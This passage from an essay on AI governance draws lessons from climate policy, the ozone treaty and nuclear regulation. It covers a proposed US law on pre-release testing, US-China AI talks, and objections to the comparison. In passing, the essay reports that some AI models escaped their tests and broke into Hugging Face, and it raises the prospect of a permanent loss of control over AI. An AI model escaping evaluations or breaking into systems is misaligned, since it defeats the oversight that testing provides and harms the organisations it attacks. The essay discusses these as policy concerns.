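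Laws last longer, but they can also be weakened. Second Thoughts praises the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, as the product of decades of patient work, but in 2025 Congress ended many of its clean energy tax credits early. The ozone treaty has lasted better, perhaps because companies that had invested in substitutes wanted the rules to stay.

The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on November 10, would move testing from an order into law. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review them, or 60 with an extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. This would protect developers from indefinite delay, but a staff shortage at the agency would weaken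 the law.

An organisation's purpose matters as much as its survival. In October, Trump announced a federal task force to coordinate government work on AI. Its job is to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Officials from the task force now oversee the accord's safety deadlines. A single US agency once both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted.

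### Acting before a disaster

Climate disasters have seldom led to reforms on the scale of the problem. *Notes from the other existential risk* explains this with the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, a movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to put in place. It argues that AI governance has the ideas and, since the Hugging Face incident, something like a crisis, but no broad movement. It predicts the usual sequence of shock, reassurance and headlines that move on to another story.

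Events since then only partly support this. The July incidents were still prompting proposals in September, and the accord followed, but it is not binding. The essay's examples were also chosen to fit its theory, and almost any failure can be explained by saying that one of the theory's three ingredients was missing.

The ozone treaty is better evidence than climate policy that governments can act early. They signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but they had a plausible theory, a visible warning and an affordable remedy. With AI there is a plausible theory and a visible warning, in models that escape their tests, so the most useful preparation may be to make the remedy cheaper. Second Thoughts gives the small example of governments requiring labels on AI-generated content once there is a reliable way to watermark it.

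A rival that resists limits can also change course. China resisted binding climate targets for years and now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, largely because they were profitable. Restraint in AI has no comparable reward. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they agreed on "joint guardrails", with no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Their clearest commitment so far is that a human should be involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

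### Objections to the comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that superintelligence will soon remake society. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades, and argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They want governments to address catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

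Much of this is compatible with the lessons above, since independent assessment and durable institutions help against ordinary harms too. Climate campaigners also have reason to regret treating resilience as a rival to prevention. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness", and although he had changed his mind by 2008, adaptation was still short of money. The disagreement is over harms that can happen before anyone adopts AI. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so without any customer first having to reorganise its business. Backup systems help a hospital recover from such an attack, but resilience cannot help after a permanent loss of control over AI, so how much to spend on prevention still depends on how likely that loss is.

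Another objection is that vivid fear leads to harmful overreaction. Nuclear accidents turned many people against nuclear power, and some countries burned more coal as a result. In June 2026 the government cut off all customers' access to two models over a flaw whose seriousness was in dispute, and critics quoted by NDTV Profit said this gave Chinese developers time to catch up. OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". The danger of overreaction is real, and it is a reason to settle tests, deadlines and appeals before a scare. The June action had none of these and still ended within three weeks, a modest disruption if the flaw was serious but a pointless one otherwise.

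Comparing AI with climate change may also bring the partisanship and fatigue of climate politics into the debate about AI. Trump has used the word "hoax" for both. The best-known bill to ban superintelligence comes from the left of American politics, and years of frightening climate messages left many people feeling helpless, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. But so far concern about AI divides the parties less than climate change does, and the bill for compulsory testing has both Republican and Democratic sponsors. Campaigners can avoid some of the danger by using climate research on institutions without copying climate slogans. The ozone treaty is a better model to offer conservatives, because Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated it.

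### When psychology replaces the argument

People can use the explanations in the earlier sections to dismiss those who disagree with them. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs, and suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. That theory is hard to test, because people who reject the warning out of fear give pollsters the same answer as people who find the argument weak.

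Sceptics can likewise dismiss worried people by saying that they give too much weight to small probabilities, or that they chose their jobs because they were already worried. Sacks similarly accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new rivals. Even if Amodei has that motive, he could still be right about the danger.

The best reply is to apply psychology to people's judgments only where those judgments can be checked. Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the next number in the series, so they could call their participants' guesses errors. Coleman and colleagues could show that people's answers were inconsistent, because people gave extinction top priority when they considered it alone but not when they ranked it against other issues. No such check exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. People who disagree about it could instead each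 name, in advance, a capability or a failure that would change their minds, and then see whether it happens.
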